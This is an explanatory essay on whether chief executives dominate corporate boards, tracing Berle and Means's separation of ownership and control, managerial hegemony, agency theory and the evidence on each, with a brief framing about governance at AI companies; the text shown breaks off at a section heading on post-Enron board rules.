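# Chief executives' dominance over corporate boards, and what it implies for AI companies

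## Who is meant to control a company, and what Berle and Means found

Under company law, a board of directors hires the chief executive, supervises their work and can dismiss them. Lawyers, economists and sociologists have argued since the 1930s about whether boards really do this. Some think the chief executive usually controls the board. Others think that boards, investors and markets keep executives in check, if imperfectly. The dispute now matters for companies that develop artificial intelligence, several of which rely on unusual boards, trusts or share structures to restrain the people who run them.

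Most of the argument starts from *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, a lawyer and an economist at Columbia University. They argued that shareholders in the largest American companies no longer decided who ran the business. This has since been known as the separation of ownership and control, and most later theories of the board assume it, whether they consider boards weak or strong.

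### The chain of authority

Shareholders elect a company's directors at an annual meeting, normally with one vote per share. The directors, acting together as the board, appoint the chief executive, set that person's pay, approve the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. The chief executive and the other executives run the business from day to day. Shareholders cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves. If they dislike the management, they can elect different directors, sell their shares or, in some cases, sue.

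Inside directors, who usually include the chief executive, also work for the company as executives. Formal rules bar independent directors from working for the company or having material business ties to it. The case for independent directors is that an executive on the board helps supervise either himself or his own boss.

All directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of a person who looks after other people's property. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and attend to the company's affairs with reasonable diligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. American courts rarely punish a business decision just because it turned out badly, so these duties are far more effective against self-dealing than against passivity. Bratton notes in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*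 (2020) that Berle and Means's 1932 book treats managers as trustees for the shareholders in some parts and argues in others that large companies also have obligations to the public.

Few shareholders of a large company attend its annual meeting. Most of those who vote do so by proxy, signing a form that authorizes somebody else to cast their votes. Management sends out the forms at the company's expense, and the people it names on them ordinarily vote for the candidates it favors. This arrangement is central to how shareholders can lose control of a company they own.

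### What control means, and five ways of having it

Means published the analysis and the figures in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), a year before the book came out. He distinguished ownership, control and management, which economists had tended to treat as the same thing. An owner has an interest in the enterprise, a controller has power over it, and a manager acts for it. Means gave the example of a child who owns a business while a guardian holds nearly all the power over it.

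People mostly exercise power over a company through its board, so Means defined control as the "actual power to select the board of directors (or its majority)". That power can come from legal voting rights or from pressure that sways the choice. He allowed for occasional exceptions, such as a bank that dictates policy to a company deeply in its debt without choosing any directors. He then sorted companies into five types, but warned that no sharp lines divide them.

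*Near-complete ownership* is the simplest form of control. Henry Ford and his family owned all of the Ford Motor Company, so its owners also controlled it.

*Majority control* means one person or a small group owns more than half of the stock and so can elect the board. For the remaining shareholders, ownership is already almost completely separate from control.

*Control through a legal device* lets someone hold most of the votes without putting up most of the money. The most common device among the very large companies was the pyramid. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second company has paid for about 26% of the second but has full control of it. A third layer reduces the stake to about 13%, and bonds or non-voting shares at each layer shrink it much faster. The Van Sweringen brothers ran eight major railroads, with combined assets of over two billion dollars, on an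 investment of less than twenty million. In the Hocking Valley Railway, at the bottom of their pyramid, their own money made up 0.25% of the capital.

Other devices concentrated the votes directly. At Dodge Brothers, four-fifths of the common stock had no vote, and the bank Dillon Read controlled the $130 million company with less than $2.25 million of voting shares. Cities Service, a utility group with about $1 billion of assets, sold one firm a million preferred shares at a face value of $1 each. Each of these shares carried a full vote, while a common share carried one-twentieth of a vote, and the block amounted to 27% of all votes. The supervoting shares that founders hold today descend from this idea. In a voting trust, shareholders hand their votes to trustees for a term of years. The trustees of New York's Interborough Rapid Transit Company could renew a five-year term five times without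 asking anybody, which gave them up to thirty years of control over the votes.

Under *minority control*, someone without a majority of the votes owns a large enough block to attract the proxies of scattered shareholders, and nobody else owns a block that could compete. Such control can be precarious, as a 1929 dispute at Standard Oil of Indiana showed. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the votes and had in effect controlled the company for years. He asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused, kept control of the company's proxy machinery and had the full support of the existing board. Rockefeller had to write to the shareholders at his own considerable expense, and he won with 59% of all outstanding votes. Means doubted that a man with less money and prestige could have done the same with a 15% stake.

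A company is under *management control* when no shareholder owns a substantial block of its stock. The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case. Its largest shareholder, an employees' savings and loan association, owned 0.34% of the stock, the twenty largest together owned 2.7%, and no director owned as much as 0.1%. In such a company, control depends on the proxy form. A shareholder can ignore it, or sign it and give the vote to a committee that management has picked. The committee then elects the board. Means concluded that management can "virtually dictate their own successors". The nearest parallel he found was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

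Means applied this scheme to the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929. They were 42 railroads, 52 utilities and 106 industrial companies, and together they held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth. Where another company held the controlling block, he traced control to whoever controlled that company and called this "ultimate" control.

| Ultimate control | Rough dividing line | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
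|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete ownership | 80% or more of the stock | 6% | 4% |
| Majority control | 50% to 80% | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | Votes far in excess of investment | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | Usually 20% to 50% | 23% | 14% |
| Management control | No known dominant stake above 5% | 44% | 58% |
| In receivership | | 1% | negligible |

Management control and legal devices together covered 65% of the companies and 80% of their wealth. Owners of half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies. The separation of ownership from control had gone furthest among railroads and utilities and least far among industrial companies, for which Means also had the poorest information. Berle and Means repeated these figures in their book and concluded that an investor in a modern company "so far surrenders his wealth to those in control" that he may become a mere recipient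 of the wages of capital.

### AT&T, and the arithmetic of doing nothing

Berle and Means's favorite example was the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. Its telephone system had assets of $4.2 billion, according to one annual report of the period, and Time called the company the largest non-governmental organization in the world. Means's tables show the number of stockholders rising from 7,535 to 454,596 over the first decades of the century. No stockholder held as much as 1% of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 4.6%.

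Lipartito and Morii's *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History* describes an earlier example of this at AT&T. Clarence Mackay, a financier, bought about 5% of the company between 1905 and 1907, four times the holding of the next largest owner, and asked for representation on the board. AT&T's president, Frederick Fish, refused, citing the fiduciary duty that exists to protect shareholders. He replied that every director had a duty to "each and all of the stockholders", so no single interest should have a seat. Mackay answered that by this logic it would be better for directors to own no stock. Fish had a respectable reason to refuse, since Mackay also ran a telegraph company whose interests clashed with AT&T's. But he was able to refuse because the directors already voted 36% of the stock through a trust agreement, and more once they had collected the proxies.

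Why did the other shareholders not object? A small calculation gives most of the answer. Suppose a shareholder owns a fraction *s* of a company. Some act of oversight, such as studying the accounts or organizing a protest vote, costs that shareholder an amount *c* and has a probability *p* of making the company better off by *G*. The shareholder pays the whole of *c* and receives only a fraction *s* of the gain. Oversight is therefore worth the trouble only if

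*s* × *p* × *G* > *c*.

AT&T had 469,801 shareholders in 1929, according to Lipartito and Morii's table, and Time put its shares at 13,132,154, worth a little over $3 billion in total. The average holder thus had about 28 shares, worth some $6,400. If this holder could spend $1,000 and be certain of preventing a mistake that would cost the company $30 million, or 1% of its value, the holder's own portion of the savings would be $64. The shareholders together would gain 30,000 times what was spent, but the one who spent it would lose $936. To break even, the holder would need to be sure of adding about $470 million, nearly a sixth of the company's value, and in practice the gain would have to be larger still, because oversight is never certain to work.

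Organizing other shareholders is expensive too. At an assumed ten cents for printing and postage, sending one letter to every AT&T shareholder would have cost about $47,000, or seven times the value of the average stake. Managers who oppose the effort can charge their costs to the company. And a shareholder who does nothing collects the same $64 if somebody else does the work. *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall* calls scattered shareholders "rationally apathetic" for these reasons. Even intelligent shareholders who are annoyed with management may throw the proxy form away or sign it as management suggests.

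The conclusion changes with *s*. A shareholder with Rockefeller's 14.5% would collect $4.35 million from the same $30 million gain and would gladly spend the $1,000. How widely the conclusion applies therefore depends on how many companies have a shareholder with a stake that large, which is a question of fact.

### Was it true?

Means said that he had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies, that he classified some of the others on "street knowledge", and that many of the percentages were careful guesses. The evidence is weak for management control, the category that made the book famous. Cheffins (2018), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*, points out that Berle and Means had direct evidence that no large shareholder existed for only 21 of the 88 companies they placed in that category. For the rest, they either presumed that management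 was in charge or found a dominant shareholder that was itself a management-controlled company. That last group fits the category poorly, because the chief executive of a railroad whose dominant shareholder is another railroad does answer to a powerful shareholder, whoever controls the parent.

Better data came within a few years from the Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress and President Roosevelt set up to study economic concentration. The committee had legal powers to demand information, and it collected the twenty largest shareholdings in each of the 200 biggest companies. Its 1940 report found that families controlled 77 of these companies, other companies controlled 56, and the two jointly controlled six, which left only 61 with no identified center of control. The economist Robert Gordon reanalyzed the same data and reached a conclusion closer to Berle and Means's.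 He removed 24 companies that other companies owned or leased outright, and noted that in many of the remaining cases the supposed controllers held under 30% of the shares, often divided among several families. He estimated that probably fewer than a third of the remaining 176 companies had a small, compact group that controlled the company through its own shares.

AT&T was not typical. Lipartito and Morii note that only one other American company had 400,000 shareholders, and only ten had more than 100,000. In their sample of about fifty companies, the twenty largest shareholders typically owned a combined 18.5% of the stock, far less than a majority but far more than at AT&T. Berle and Means's description seems to have been premature for the 1930s but about right for the 1950s. By 1950, according to a study that Cheffins cites, at least three-quarters of chief executives and chairmen of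 large companies owned less than 1% of the votes. The economist Robert Larner repeated the 1929 analysis for 1963, using a 10% threshold for minority control, and found no controlling owner in 169 of the 200 largest companies.

In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin questioned the separation of ownership from control. He argued that families and banks could still control companies that researchers had classified as management-controlled, because a family can spread its holdings among relatives, trusts and nominees so that no large block appears on the record. He suggested that the separation might be a "pseudofact", something a whole discipline accepts without having established it. His best point, in a passage that Lipartito and Morii quote, was that Berle and Means had "merely assumed, rather than demonstrated" that control passes to management once no large block remains. Even if a company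 has no visible controlling owner, it takes further evidence to show that its managers control it.

Bank records make it possible to test part of Zeitlin's charge. A 1968 congressional report examined 49 large banks, which held shares as trustees for their customers. Of 650 big companies, nearly a third had at least 5% of their common stock held by one of these banks, and nearly three-fifths had a representative of one on their board. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, review the evidence and find that the banks made very little use of this potential control. When a company disappointed them, they generally sold the shares. Bankers sat on boards mostly because the executives had invited them. A bank that used its customers' shares to win business for itself risked a lawsuit, and many banks had internal rules that kept their holdings below 10% of any one company.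 Even David Kotz, who argued that ultimate power lay with the bankers, found bank control at only 52 of 200 companies.

The family part of the charge is harder to settle, since a well-hidden holding looks the same as no holding. Studies of the 1960s and 1970s gave wildly different totals, partly because they used different thresholds for control. Most of those who doubted the separation counted any stake of 5% as enough, and Cheffins and Bank think a 10% threshold would probably have reversed several of the results. The threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because Edward Herman also used 5% in his 1981 book and put 83% of the 200 largest companies under management control. He asked whether the holders formed a controlling group. Lawrence Pedersen and William Tabb counted any single party with 5% as controlling, and found only 15% of a longer list of companies under management control.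 A list of shareholdings shows who owns a block, but not whether the owner uses it to control the company.

The most direct modern challenge came from the finance scholar Clifford Holderness, who read the filings of 375 randomly chosen listed American companies for 1995. In 96% of them, at least one shareholder owned 5% or more. Among those companies, the largest stake averaged 26%, and a family held it in just over half. Directors and officers together owned 24% on average across the sample. If the sample is typical, few listed American companies are owned entirely by small shareholders like the one with 28 shares in AT&T.

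Cheffins and Bank reply mainly that Holderness sampled companies of every size, and that small listed companies have always had more concentrated ownership than very large ones. Companies in the S&P 500 were a little over a tenth of those on the main American exchanges but made up about three-quarters of the market value. One study of the 1990s found that 61% of the 500 largest companies had no shareholder with as much as 10%, and another found the same of 16 of the 20 largest. Holderness can therefore be right about most listed companies even if Berle and Means are still right about the large ones that account for most of the market's value.

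Cheffins and Bank also doubt Holderness's figures themselves, but this argument is weaker. Marco Becht studied nearly all companies on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq and found that 49% and 42% of them, respectively, had no shareholder with at least 5%. That is hard to reconcile with Holderness's figure of 4%, which came from what amounts to a random sample of the same population. But Becht relied on a commercial database, and Cheffins and Bank concede that Holderness's hand-collected data may have been more accurate. They add that in 2004 only 30% of the medium-sized companies in one S&P index, and 36% of the small ones in another, had a founder, insider, government or corporate group with more than 10%. However, those indices admitted only companies with at least half of their shares in public hands, which excluded the most tightly held companies.

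They conclude that the separation of ownership and control was never total, but is still the right place to begin when thinking about large American companies. That seems correct for the very largest, but it needs updating because large institutions now hold many of the shares that individuals once did, and some founders have kept control through supervoting shares.

Dispersed ownership is a less safe assumption outside the United States. Lipartito and Morii cite an estimate that only about 36% of companies worldwide are widely held, though the figures are much higher in the United States and Britain. In many countries, families still control large companies through pyramids like the Van Sweringens'. Holderness thinks ownership is about as concentrated in the United States as elsewhere, but his is the minority view. Where a family picks the board, a chief executive from outside the family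 clearly answers to that family, so American findings about executive power may not apply.

None of this shows that the separation does harm. In 1983 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland used Means's own classification to look for effects in data from the 1920s and 1930s. They found no relation between executive pay and the type of control in any of three datasets, and a relation between profits and the type of control in only one of five tests. Because so many of Means's labels were presumptions, the tests could easily have missed a real effect. According to Bratton, Means replied that the book had never claimed that management-controlled companies were inefficient. Lipartito and Morii argue that later economists misread the book. In their account, Berle and Means worried less about idle managers than about any inside group, including a clique of larger shareholders, that could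 use its hold on the board to enrich itself at everyone else's expense.

Even if they were all exact, the 1932 figures also could not show whether the board or the chief executive controlled a company. Means used "management" loosely, sometimes for the board alone and sometimes for the senior executives as well. His category of management control includes both companies whose directors choose their own successors and supervise the chief executive strictly, and companies whose chief executive chooses the directors. The theory of managerial hegemony holds that the chief executive usually chooses them.

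## The view that chief executives control their boards

If directors and executives together took control from the shareholders, the executives may then have taken it from the directors. *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004) raises this possibility and notes that most researchers who have studied boards and executives believe it happened.

Supporters of managerial hegemony theory accept that a board can legally dismiss its chief executive. They argue that it seldom will if the chief executive chose its members, decides what they hear and can make life unpleasant for those who object. The strict version of the theory adds that the number of directors from outside the company makes little difference, because the chief executive picks and briefs them all.

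### Mace's interviews

Myles Mace, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed executives and directors in the 1960s about what boards did, and published the results in *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). The myth was the idea, found in corporate statutes, that directors managed the company's business.

Mace found that directors did three things. They advised the president (then a common title for the chief executive) when he asked. They provided a little discipline, because executives prepared more carefully when they had to face a board. And they replaced the president in a crisis.

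Boards did not do most of what the law books described. Dent (1981) collects the relevant passages in *The Revolution in Corporate Governance, The Monitoring Board, and The Director's Duty*. Outside directors, who held no executive job at the company, did not set its strategy, ask significant questions or, except in a crisis, choose its president. The executives settled their disagreements before the meeting, and the board then approved the result after a little friendly discussion, usually unanimously.

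Mace's explanation was that many outside directors were themselves busy presidents of other companies, who could not reasonably be expected to do the homework needed to understand somebody else's business. They also regarded the outside director's role as a minor one on their own boards, and behaved accordingly on other people's. According to *Corporate directors' implicit theories of the roles and duties of boards* (Boivie, Withers and colleagues, 2021), Mace had found in earlier work on small companies that a board was about as effective as the management wanted it to be.

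Interviews can miss quiet influence, such as a phone call that stops a plan before it reaches a meeting. But one would expect directors to exaggerate their own importance, and those interviewed played it down.

### From a description to a theory

Melvin Eisenberg, a law professor, based an argument about corporate structure on this description in *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976). In what he called the received legal model, the board selects the officers, sets policy and manages the business, but in the working model it normally does none of these things. Eisenberg thought that no reform would enable a part-time board to manage a large company. He proposed that boards stop claiming to manage the business and concentrate on monitoring the executives, with a majority of independent directors.

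Eisenberg also hoped that large institutional shareholders would act as a counterweight to management. Soderquist doubted this in a 1977 *Book Review* of Eisenberg's work. He wrote that professional investors follow the rule "support management or sell out", and he thought this sensible. If he was right, shareholders would not make up for a weak board.

In *Corporate Control, Corporate Power* (1981), the economist Edward Herman compared managers with their rivals for power, mainly bankers and wealthy families, and concluded that managers held the power. But he also found that they still pursued growth and profits, and had not become more socially responsible. An executive can therefore dominate the board and still have to run the company much as an owner would.

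Jay Lorsch, also of Harvard Business School, and Elizabeth MacIver surveyed and interviewed directors in the 1980s for *Pawns or Potentates* (1989). Lorsch wrote 25 years later that they had found boards "acting more like pawns", and that chief executives more often than not held the real power over major decisions. Like Mace's book, *Pawns or Potentates* makes an exception for crises, and it describes boards as much less engaged in normal times.

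A board that intervenes only in a crisis may still save a company, but it lets the chief executive run things until the damage is plain to everybody. It also depends on somebody telling the directors that there is a crisis.

### How a chief executive could capture a board

These writers describe five mechanisms, each of which should have observable effects. But if chief executives dominated every board equally, comparing companies would show no effect of domination. The most useful evidence therefore comes from companies where a mechanism is missing or has changed.

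Chief executives can start by choosing the directors. Management's candidates usually won, so an executive who controlled the nominations chose the board. Roderick Hills, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told a Senate committee in 1976 that outside directors were too often old friends of the chief executive who "would rather resign from the board than severely criticize" him. Another witness denied that presidents recruited their friends. Nominating committees only partly solved this problem. The recruitment firm Korn/Ferry found in 1979 that the average committee at billion-dollar industrial companies had one inside director and four outside directors. Two of the four outsiders had ties to the company, so people close to management still had a majority.

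If this mechanism operates, the chief executive should suggest or vet most candidates, new directors should often know the chief executive already, and co-opted directors, those appointed after the chief executive took office, should be more lenient than those who were there before. Researchers have since tested the last prediction with appointment records. The mechanism would look weak if co-opted directors dismissed chief executives as readily as other directors do. A prior friendship alone is weak evidence for the mechanism, because a chief executive's friends may also be good directors.

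Control of information may matter more than friendship, because even a director with no ties to the chief executive depends on others to learn about the company. Dent writes that the chief executive's staff prepared the board papers, which usually arrived too late for outside directors to digest. Outside directors had no staff of their own, and most came from other industries because antitrust law generally kept competitors' executives off the board. Eisenberg added that executives at many companies withheld some categories of information from the board entirely. Directors relied on reports from the people whose performance the reports were supposed to measure, or from accountants who depended on those people for work.

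Where a chief executive controls the board, directors will probably learn about serious problems late, and from newspapers, regulators or departing employees. Evidence against such control would be a board that hears directly from auditors and staff, hires its own advisers and finds problems the chief executive has not mentioned.

Fogel and Ma offer some indirect evidence from the sudden deaths of directors. A company's shareholders lost significant value when an independent director with powerful social connections died, but not when other independent directors did. Fogel and Ma think that well-connected directors have better access to information, more credibility when they challenge executives, or both. If so, most independent directors lack what they would need to challenge a chief executive. Some of the loss might reflect the contacts that died with the director. But those contacts would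 not explain as easily why companies with more powerful independent directors also made fewer value-destroying acquisitions and held their chief executives more accountable.

*Control of the agenda* is easier for someone who works at the company full time. Eisenberg reported that few boards met for more than 36 hours a year, and that directors spent about as long preparing. Korn/Ferry's median, including committee work, was similar, at a little over 70 hours in total. A chief executive who works 50 hours a week for 48 weeks puts in 2,400 hours, more than thirty times as many. Directors of the largest multinationals spend more time, about seventeen hours a month by one estimate, but still less than a tenth of the chief executive's hours. As early as 1874, an investigating committee at the Pennsylvania Railroad, which Means later used as his extreme case of management control, concluded that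 circumstances had reduced the railroad's outside directors to ciphers.

A board controlled by its chief executive can be expected to spend its meetings listening to presentations and to reject hardly any proposals. But unanimous votes are poor evidence of this control. An executive who expects the board to refuse a proposal will not bring it, so a powerful board can also have a record of unbroken approval. The number of plans that executives dropped or rewrote after sounding out the directors would be more informative. A board that sets its own agenda, or regularly meets without the chief executive, would be evidence against this view.

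The chief executive may also *reward or isolate directors*. According to Eisenberg, between a fifth and a quarter of outside directors were lawyers or investment bankers, most of whom sold services to the companies whose boards they sat on. A lawyer who annoyed the chief executive could lose a client, and other directors could lose their seats. In a survey by the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles, more than 36% of industrial companies said they had "fired" directors. In 1973, a speaker at a conference of corporate secretaries compared a good director to a mushroom, to be kept in the dark, fed manure and cut down if his head appeared.

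The survey figure needs some care, since a company might drop a director for laziness as well as for dissent. Directors in the 1970s also had little money at stake in their fees. The median was under $8,000 in 1976, and Hills told the senators that too many large companies paid plainly too little to be expecting real work. If directors were dependent, it was probably on outside business, prestige and invitations to other boards. Higher fees since then may have made directors take the work more seriously, but have also given them more to lose. Directors' dependence helps chief executives control boards if directors who object tend to lose business, committee posts and seats, but not if they keep them and other companies still invite them onto boards.

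Finally, a chief executive benefits from *norms against open dissent*, whether or not he did anything to create them. According to *Understanding the “Sociology” of the Board*, a textbook chapter, boards officially encourage tough questions, but a director who presses one for too long breaks an unwritten rule. A director can occasionally vote against the majority, but after several such votes, colleagues may ask whether he is for or against management and whether he has a hidden agenda.

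Flattery and agreement can hurt the chief executive too. *Set up for a Fall* draws on surveys of American chief executives, other senior managers and directors between 2001 and 2007. It links heavy flattery and agreement to overconfidence in chief executives, who then become less likely to change a failing strategy. A chief executive in this position may sincerely believe the board agrees with him.

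Strong norms of this kind should lead directors to complain in private but vote in favor, and to speak differently once the chief executive has left the room. If directors say the same things with and without the chief executive present, their silence in meetings probably means they agree.

### Kosnik's test on greenmail

Most of this evidence is what directors and executives told researchers. Rita Kosnik's *Greenmail* (1987) was an early attempt to test managerial hegemony against agency theory by looking at what boards did.

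Greenmail is a payment to make a hostile investor go away. The company buys back the investor's shares above the market price and doesn't offer that price to anyone else. Suppose a company has 10 million shares worth $50 each, and an investor who might try to take it over has bought a million of them. If the company buys them back for $60 million, the other shareholders have overpaid by $10 million, or about $1.11 for each share they hold, and the executives have removed a threat to their jobs. Greenmail is a good test of whether chief executives control their boards because the executives' interests are so likely to conflict with the shareholders'.

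Kosnik compared companies that paid greenmail between 1979 and 1983 with companies that resisted it. Those that resisted had more outside directors and more directors with executive experience. This fits agency theory, under which some boards can supervise executives and the boards that resisted should look better equipped to do so. If boards simply did what executives wanted, their composition should not matter much.

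This is evidence against the strict version of managerial hegemony. The finding about executive experience is especially hard to reconcile with it, since Mace and others expected executives to be passive on each other's boards. But the study could not show that the outside directors stopped the payments. A chief executive willing to face down a raider may also be comfortable with outside directors, in which case the board's composition would reflect his attitude rather than restrain him. The fact that some companies paid is still consistent with the weaker claim that many boards, though not all, protect the people they are supposed to supervise.

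### Agency theory and class hegemony

Agency theorists can accept much of what Mace saw, but they doubt that it lasts. In their view, a board controlled by its chief executive costs shareholders money, which gives somebody a reason to replace the directors, pay the executives in shares or take over the company. Dallas (1988), in *Two Models of Corporate Governance*, sets out an optimistic version of the argument, in which shareholders would already have bargained for closer board supervision if it were worth the cost, and companies with bad arrangements would lose out to companies with better ones.

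Dallas rejects the view that managers are agents carrying out a bargain. In her "power model", managers use their strategic position inside the company to reduce everybody else's influence. The central disagreement is whether the people harmed by a captured board can change it without the cooperation of those who benefit. Where management controls the nominations and the proxy forms, shareholders cannot easily strike the bargain that the optimists assume. They can still sell their shares, though, and a low share price may attract a buyer who will dismiss the executives.

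Mizruchi describes a result that favors agency theory on this point. James and Soref studied dismissals of chief executives at the 500 largest American manufacturers in 1965, in the middle of the period Mace wrote about. A fall in profits the year before was the strongest predictor of dismissal, while whether owners or managers controlled the company had no significant effect. Someone evidently held chief executives to account for bad results even at companies with no large owner. That fits Mace's observation that boards act in a crisis, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that chief executives are safe when there is no controlling shareholder.

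Several writers cited in support of managerial hegemony thought the problem could be fixed, and few of the best known of them accepted the version of the theory in which reform is hopeless. Eisenberg proposed a better design for the board. Lipton and Lorsch, in *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance*, blamed boards for not using the powers they had and found no fault with the law.

Class-hegemony theorists think power over companies lies with an elite of bankers, wealthy families and people who sit on several boards. Two companies that share a director have an interlocking directorate. Writing about the banker J. P. Morgan in 1930, Lewis Corey argued that scattered share ownership had made it easier for financiers to control companies they did not own, partly through shared directors. If class-hegemony theorists are right, a chief executive is powerful only while the elite approves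 of him, and bankers and well-connected directors should be able to remove him even when he has filled his board with friends. Managerial-hegemony theorists would expect them to fail.

The two accounts can overlap, since an elite network can protect the executives in it. The sociologist Richard Benton found that ties among directors and executives at different companies helped managers keep control through 2006, at shareholders' expense, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

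### Whether the old interviews still describe boards

One objection is that all these interviews are old. The average American board had five inside directors in 1973 and two, out of eleven, by 1998, according to Dallas's *The Multiple Roles of Corporate Boards of Directors*. Stock exchanges later required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. strategy+business notes that reform was already under way when *Pawns or Potentates* came out, and Lorsch himself has since written of significant and positive changes. By the 1990s, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Twenty-First Century Boardroom* described the chief executive's "unchallengeable control" as fading.

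The objection is strong against only some of the mechanisms. Independence rules bar many of the business ties that Eisenberg counted, and independent nominating committees at least reduce the chief executive's formal role in choosing directors. But independent directors still work part time and get most of their information about the company from its executives. Independence may even increase this reliance, because people with no ties to a company usually know less about it.

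Early evidence suggested that new directors might not be enough. The law professor Lewis Solomon examined three boards that had been restructured after corporate scandals in the 1970s. He found that the new directors came from the same elite as the old ones and were not notably more aggressive. Dent replied that Solomon had never explained what they should have been more aggressive about. That criticism is fair, since a board may be quiet because its company is well run.

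Boivie and colleagues interviewed 50 directors and executives long after the main reforms. Some directors thought their job was to protect shareholders and others thought it was to support management, but virtually all saw themselves as the executives' strategic partners. They generally believed that chief executives acted in the company's interests and did not see guarding against self-serving managers as their main task. They expect to influence strategy, unlike the ornamental directors of 1971, but they are not the watchdogs that reformers wanted. A director who trusts the chief executive and helps design the strategy may find it hard to notice when either has gone wrong.

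The reforms have therefore made Mace's description of boards more outdated than his explanation of why they were that way. Friends and subordinates of the chief executive hold fewer seats, but directors still depend on executives for information and prefer to get along with them. How much this matters will vary by company, and five questions help to assess it.

1. *Who selects the directors?* The bylaws name the body that nominates them. It is also worth finding out who suggested each candidate, who could have vetoed them, and how many joined under the current chief executive.

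2. *Who informs them?* A board is better placed if auditors, safety staff and other employees can reach it without going through the chief executive, and if it has the time and expertise to understand what they report.

3. *What do they depend on?* Fees, shares, business for their own firms, friendships and future invitations can all make a director reluctant to object. Formal independence rules cover only some of these.

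4. *Who can remove the chief executive?* At most companies a majority of the board can. Mintzberg, in *The Board as Bee*, regards control, which includes this power, as the only thing of real consequence that boards do, and a rather limited one. A bee can sting, but not often. Directors who dismiss a chief executive cannot run the company themselves, and must quickly find someone else to depend on.

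5. *Would a removal hold?* A founder with most of the votes can respond to a dismissal by replacing the directors who voted for it. A chief executive with no votes at all may get the same result if the senior staff, the lenders or the largest customers would leave with him.

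## The view that boards do check chief executives

Many economists think that boards restrain chief executives, while accepting that chief executives know more than their directors and have a say in choosing them. Some think the board checks executives' decisions for shareholders who are too scattered to do it themselves. Others think the board and the chief executive bargain over how closely the board will watch, and that a strong record gets the executive better terms.

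Both groups can accept Mace's account of the 1960s. The passivity he found among directors may have been a failure that reform later corrected, or many of those directors may have had a successful chief executive and little reason to interfere.

### Agency costs, and who ends up paying them

Modern agency theory comes from *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. According to Stulz's *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), it is the most cited paper in financial economics. Jensen and Meckling started from the fact that a manager makes decisions with other people's money and has interests of his own. They defined agency costs as the sum of what the owners spend to monitor the manager, what the manager spends to reassure them, and the value still lost because further precautions would cost more than they save.

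Suppose a founder owns all of a company and would enjoy a corporate jet as much as $300,000 in cash. The jet costs $1 million, so the founder does not buy it. After selling 80% of the shares, the founder would bear only $200,000 of the cost and would buy the jet, wasting $700,000. Investors who expect this will pay $800,000 less for their shares. The founder then loses $1 million in total for $300,000 of enjoyment, and so bears the whole $700,000 of waste. If an auditor could reliably prevent the purchase for $100,000, the founder would be $600,000 better off hiring one before the sale.

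So managers may want somebody to watch them, which is the basis for the optimistic view that Dallas criticized. But the argument is strongest when a manager is selling shares. A professional manager who takes over forty years later is not selling shares, so investors' foresight costs him much less. If he buys the jet, the shareholders at the time bear nearly all the loss.

Jensen and Meckling's remedy was mainly financial. Stulz explains that a company that borrows more needs less money from outside shareholders, so its managers can own a larger fraction of the shares and bear more of the cost of their own decisions. Jensen's work with Eugene Fama a few years later gave the board a central role.

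### Managing decisions and controlling them

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen divided decision-making into four steps: proposing a decision, approving it, carrying it out and checking the results. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and checking "decision control". They argued that when managers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions, an organization tends to survive only if it gives the two to different people. In a large company, executives handle decision management and the board has the final say in decision control.

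If a chief executive wants a $500 million factory, for instance, his staff draw up the plan, the board approves it, the staff build the factory, and the board later compares its sales with the forecast. The directors need a forecast made before the company spent the money and accounts they can trust afterward, but they do not need to know how to build a factory. Mace's finding that boards rarely asked a significant question is a serious objection to this view, but his finding that they did not set strategy is not, because checking a chief executive's plans is a much smaller job than managing the business.

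Fama and Jensen thought that outside directors would monitor chief executives to protect their own reputations. Most of these directors held senior positions elsewhere and wanted other organizations to see them as good judges of decisions. Mace had studied the same kind of busy executives and concluded that they would not challenge each other. Who is right depends on who hires directors. A director who stands up to a chief executive will get more invitations if most boards want people who protect shareholders, but agreeable directors will get them if executives control most boards. Either situation can sustain itself, so concern for reputation could increase a board's weakness as easily as its strength.

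Takeovers are supposed to remove bad managers when boards fail to. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion under its present managers and $15 billion under better ones. A bidder can offer shareholders $14 billion, replace the managers and keep $1 billion, less expenses. Stulz writes that in the early 1980s Jensen argued forcefully for leaving the takeover market alone, partly because it removed incompetent or entrenched managers whom boards had failed to remove.

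The threat of a takeover, however, deters only severe mismanagement. Studies from the 1980s estimated that shareholders in buyouts received a premium of roughly 40% to 50% over the earlier market value. At a premium of 40%, a bid makes sense only for a buyer who can raise the company's value by more than 40%. Managers who waste a tenth of their company's value have little to fear from bidders, and only the board is likely to stop them.

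Jensen also identified a weakness in the argument that badly controlled organizations die out. Many companies own a business that produces a lot of cash with little effort, and their managers can waste the cash for years with little risk of failure. His example was the oil companies, which destroyed shareholders' wealth by spending the proceeds of high oil prices on unrelated businesses. He recommended that such companies pay the money out, or borrow so heavily that they had to hand it to lenders. Since a company can survive years of such waste, its survival is weak evidence that its board controls its managers.

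### The monitoring board and the rules after Enron

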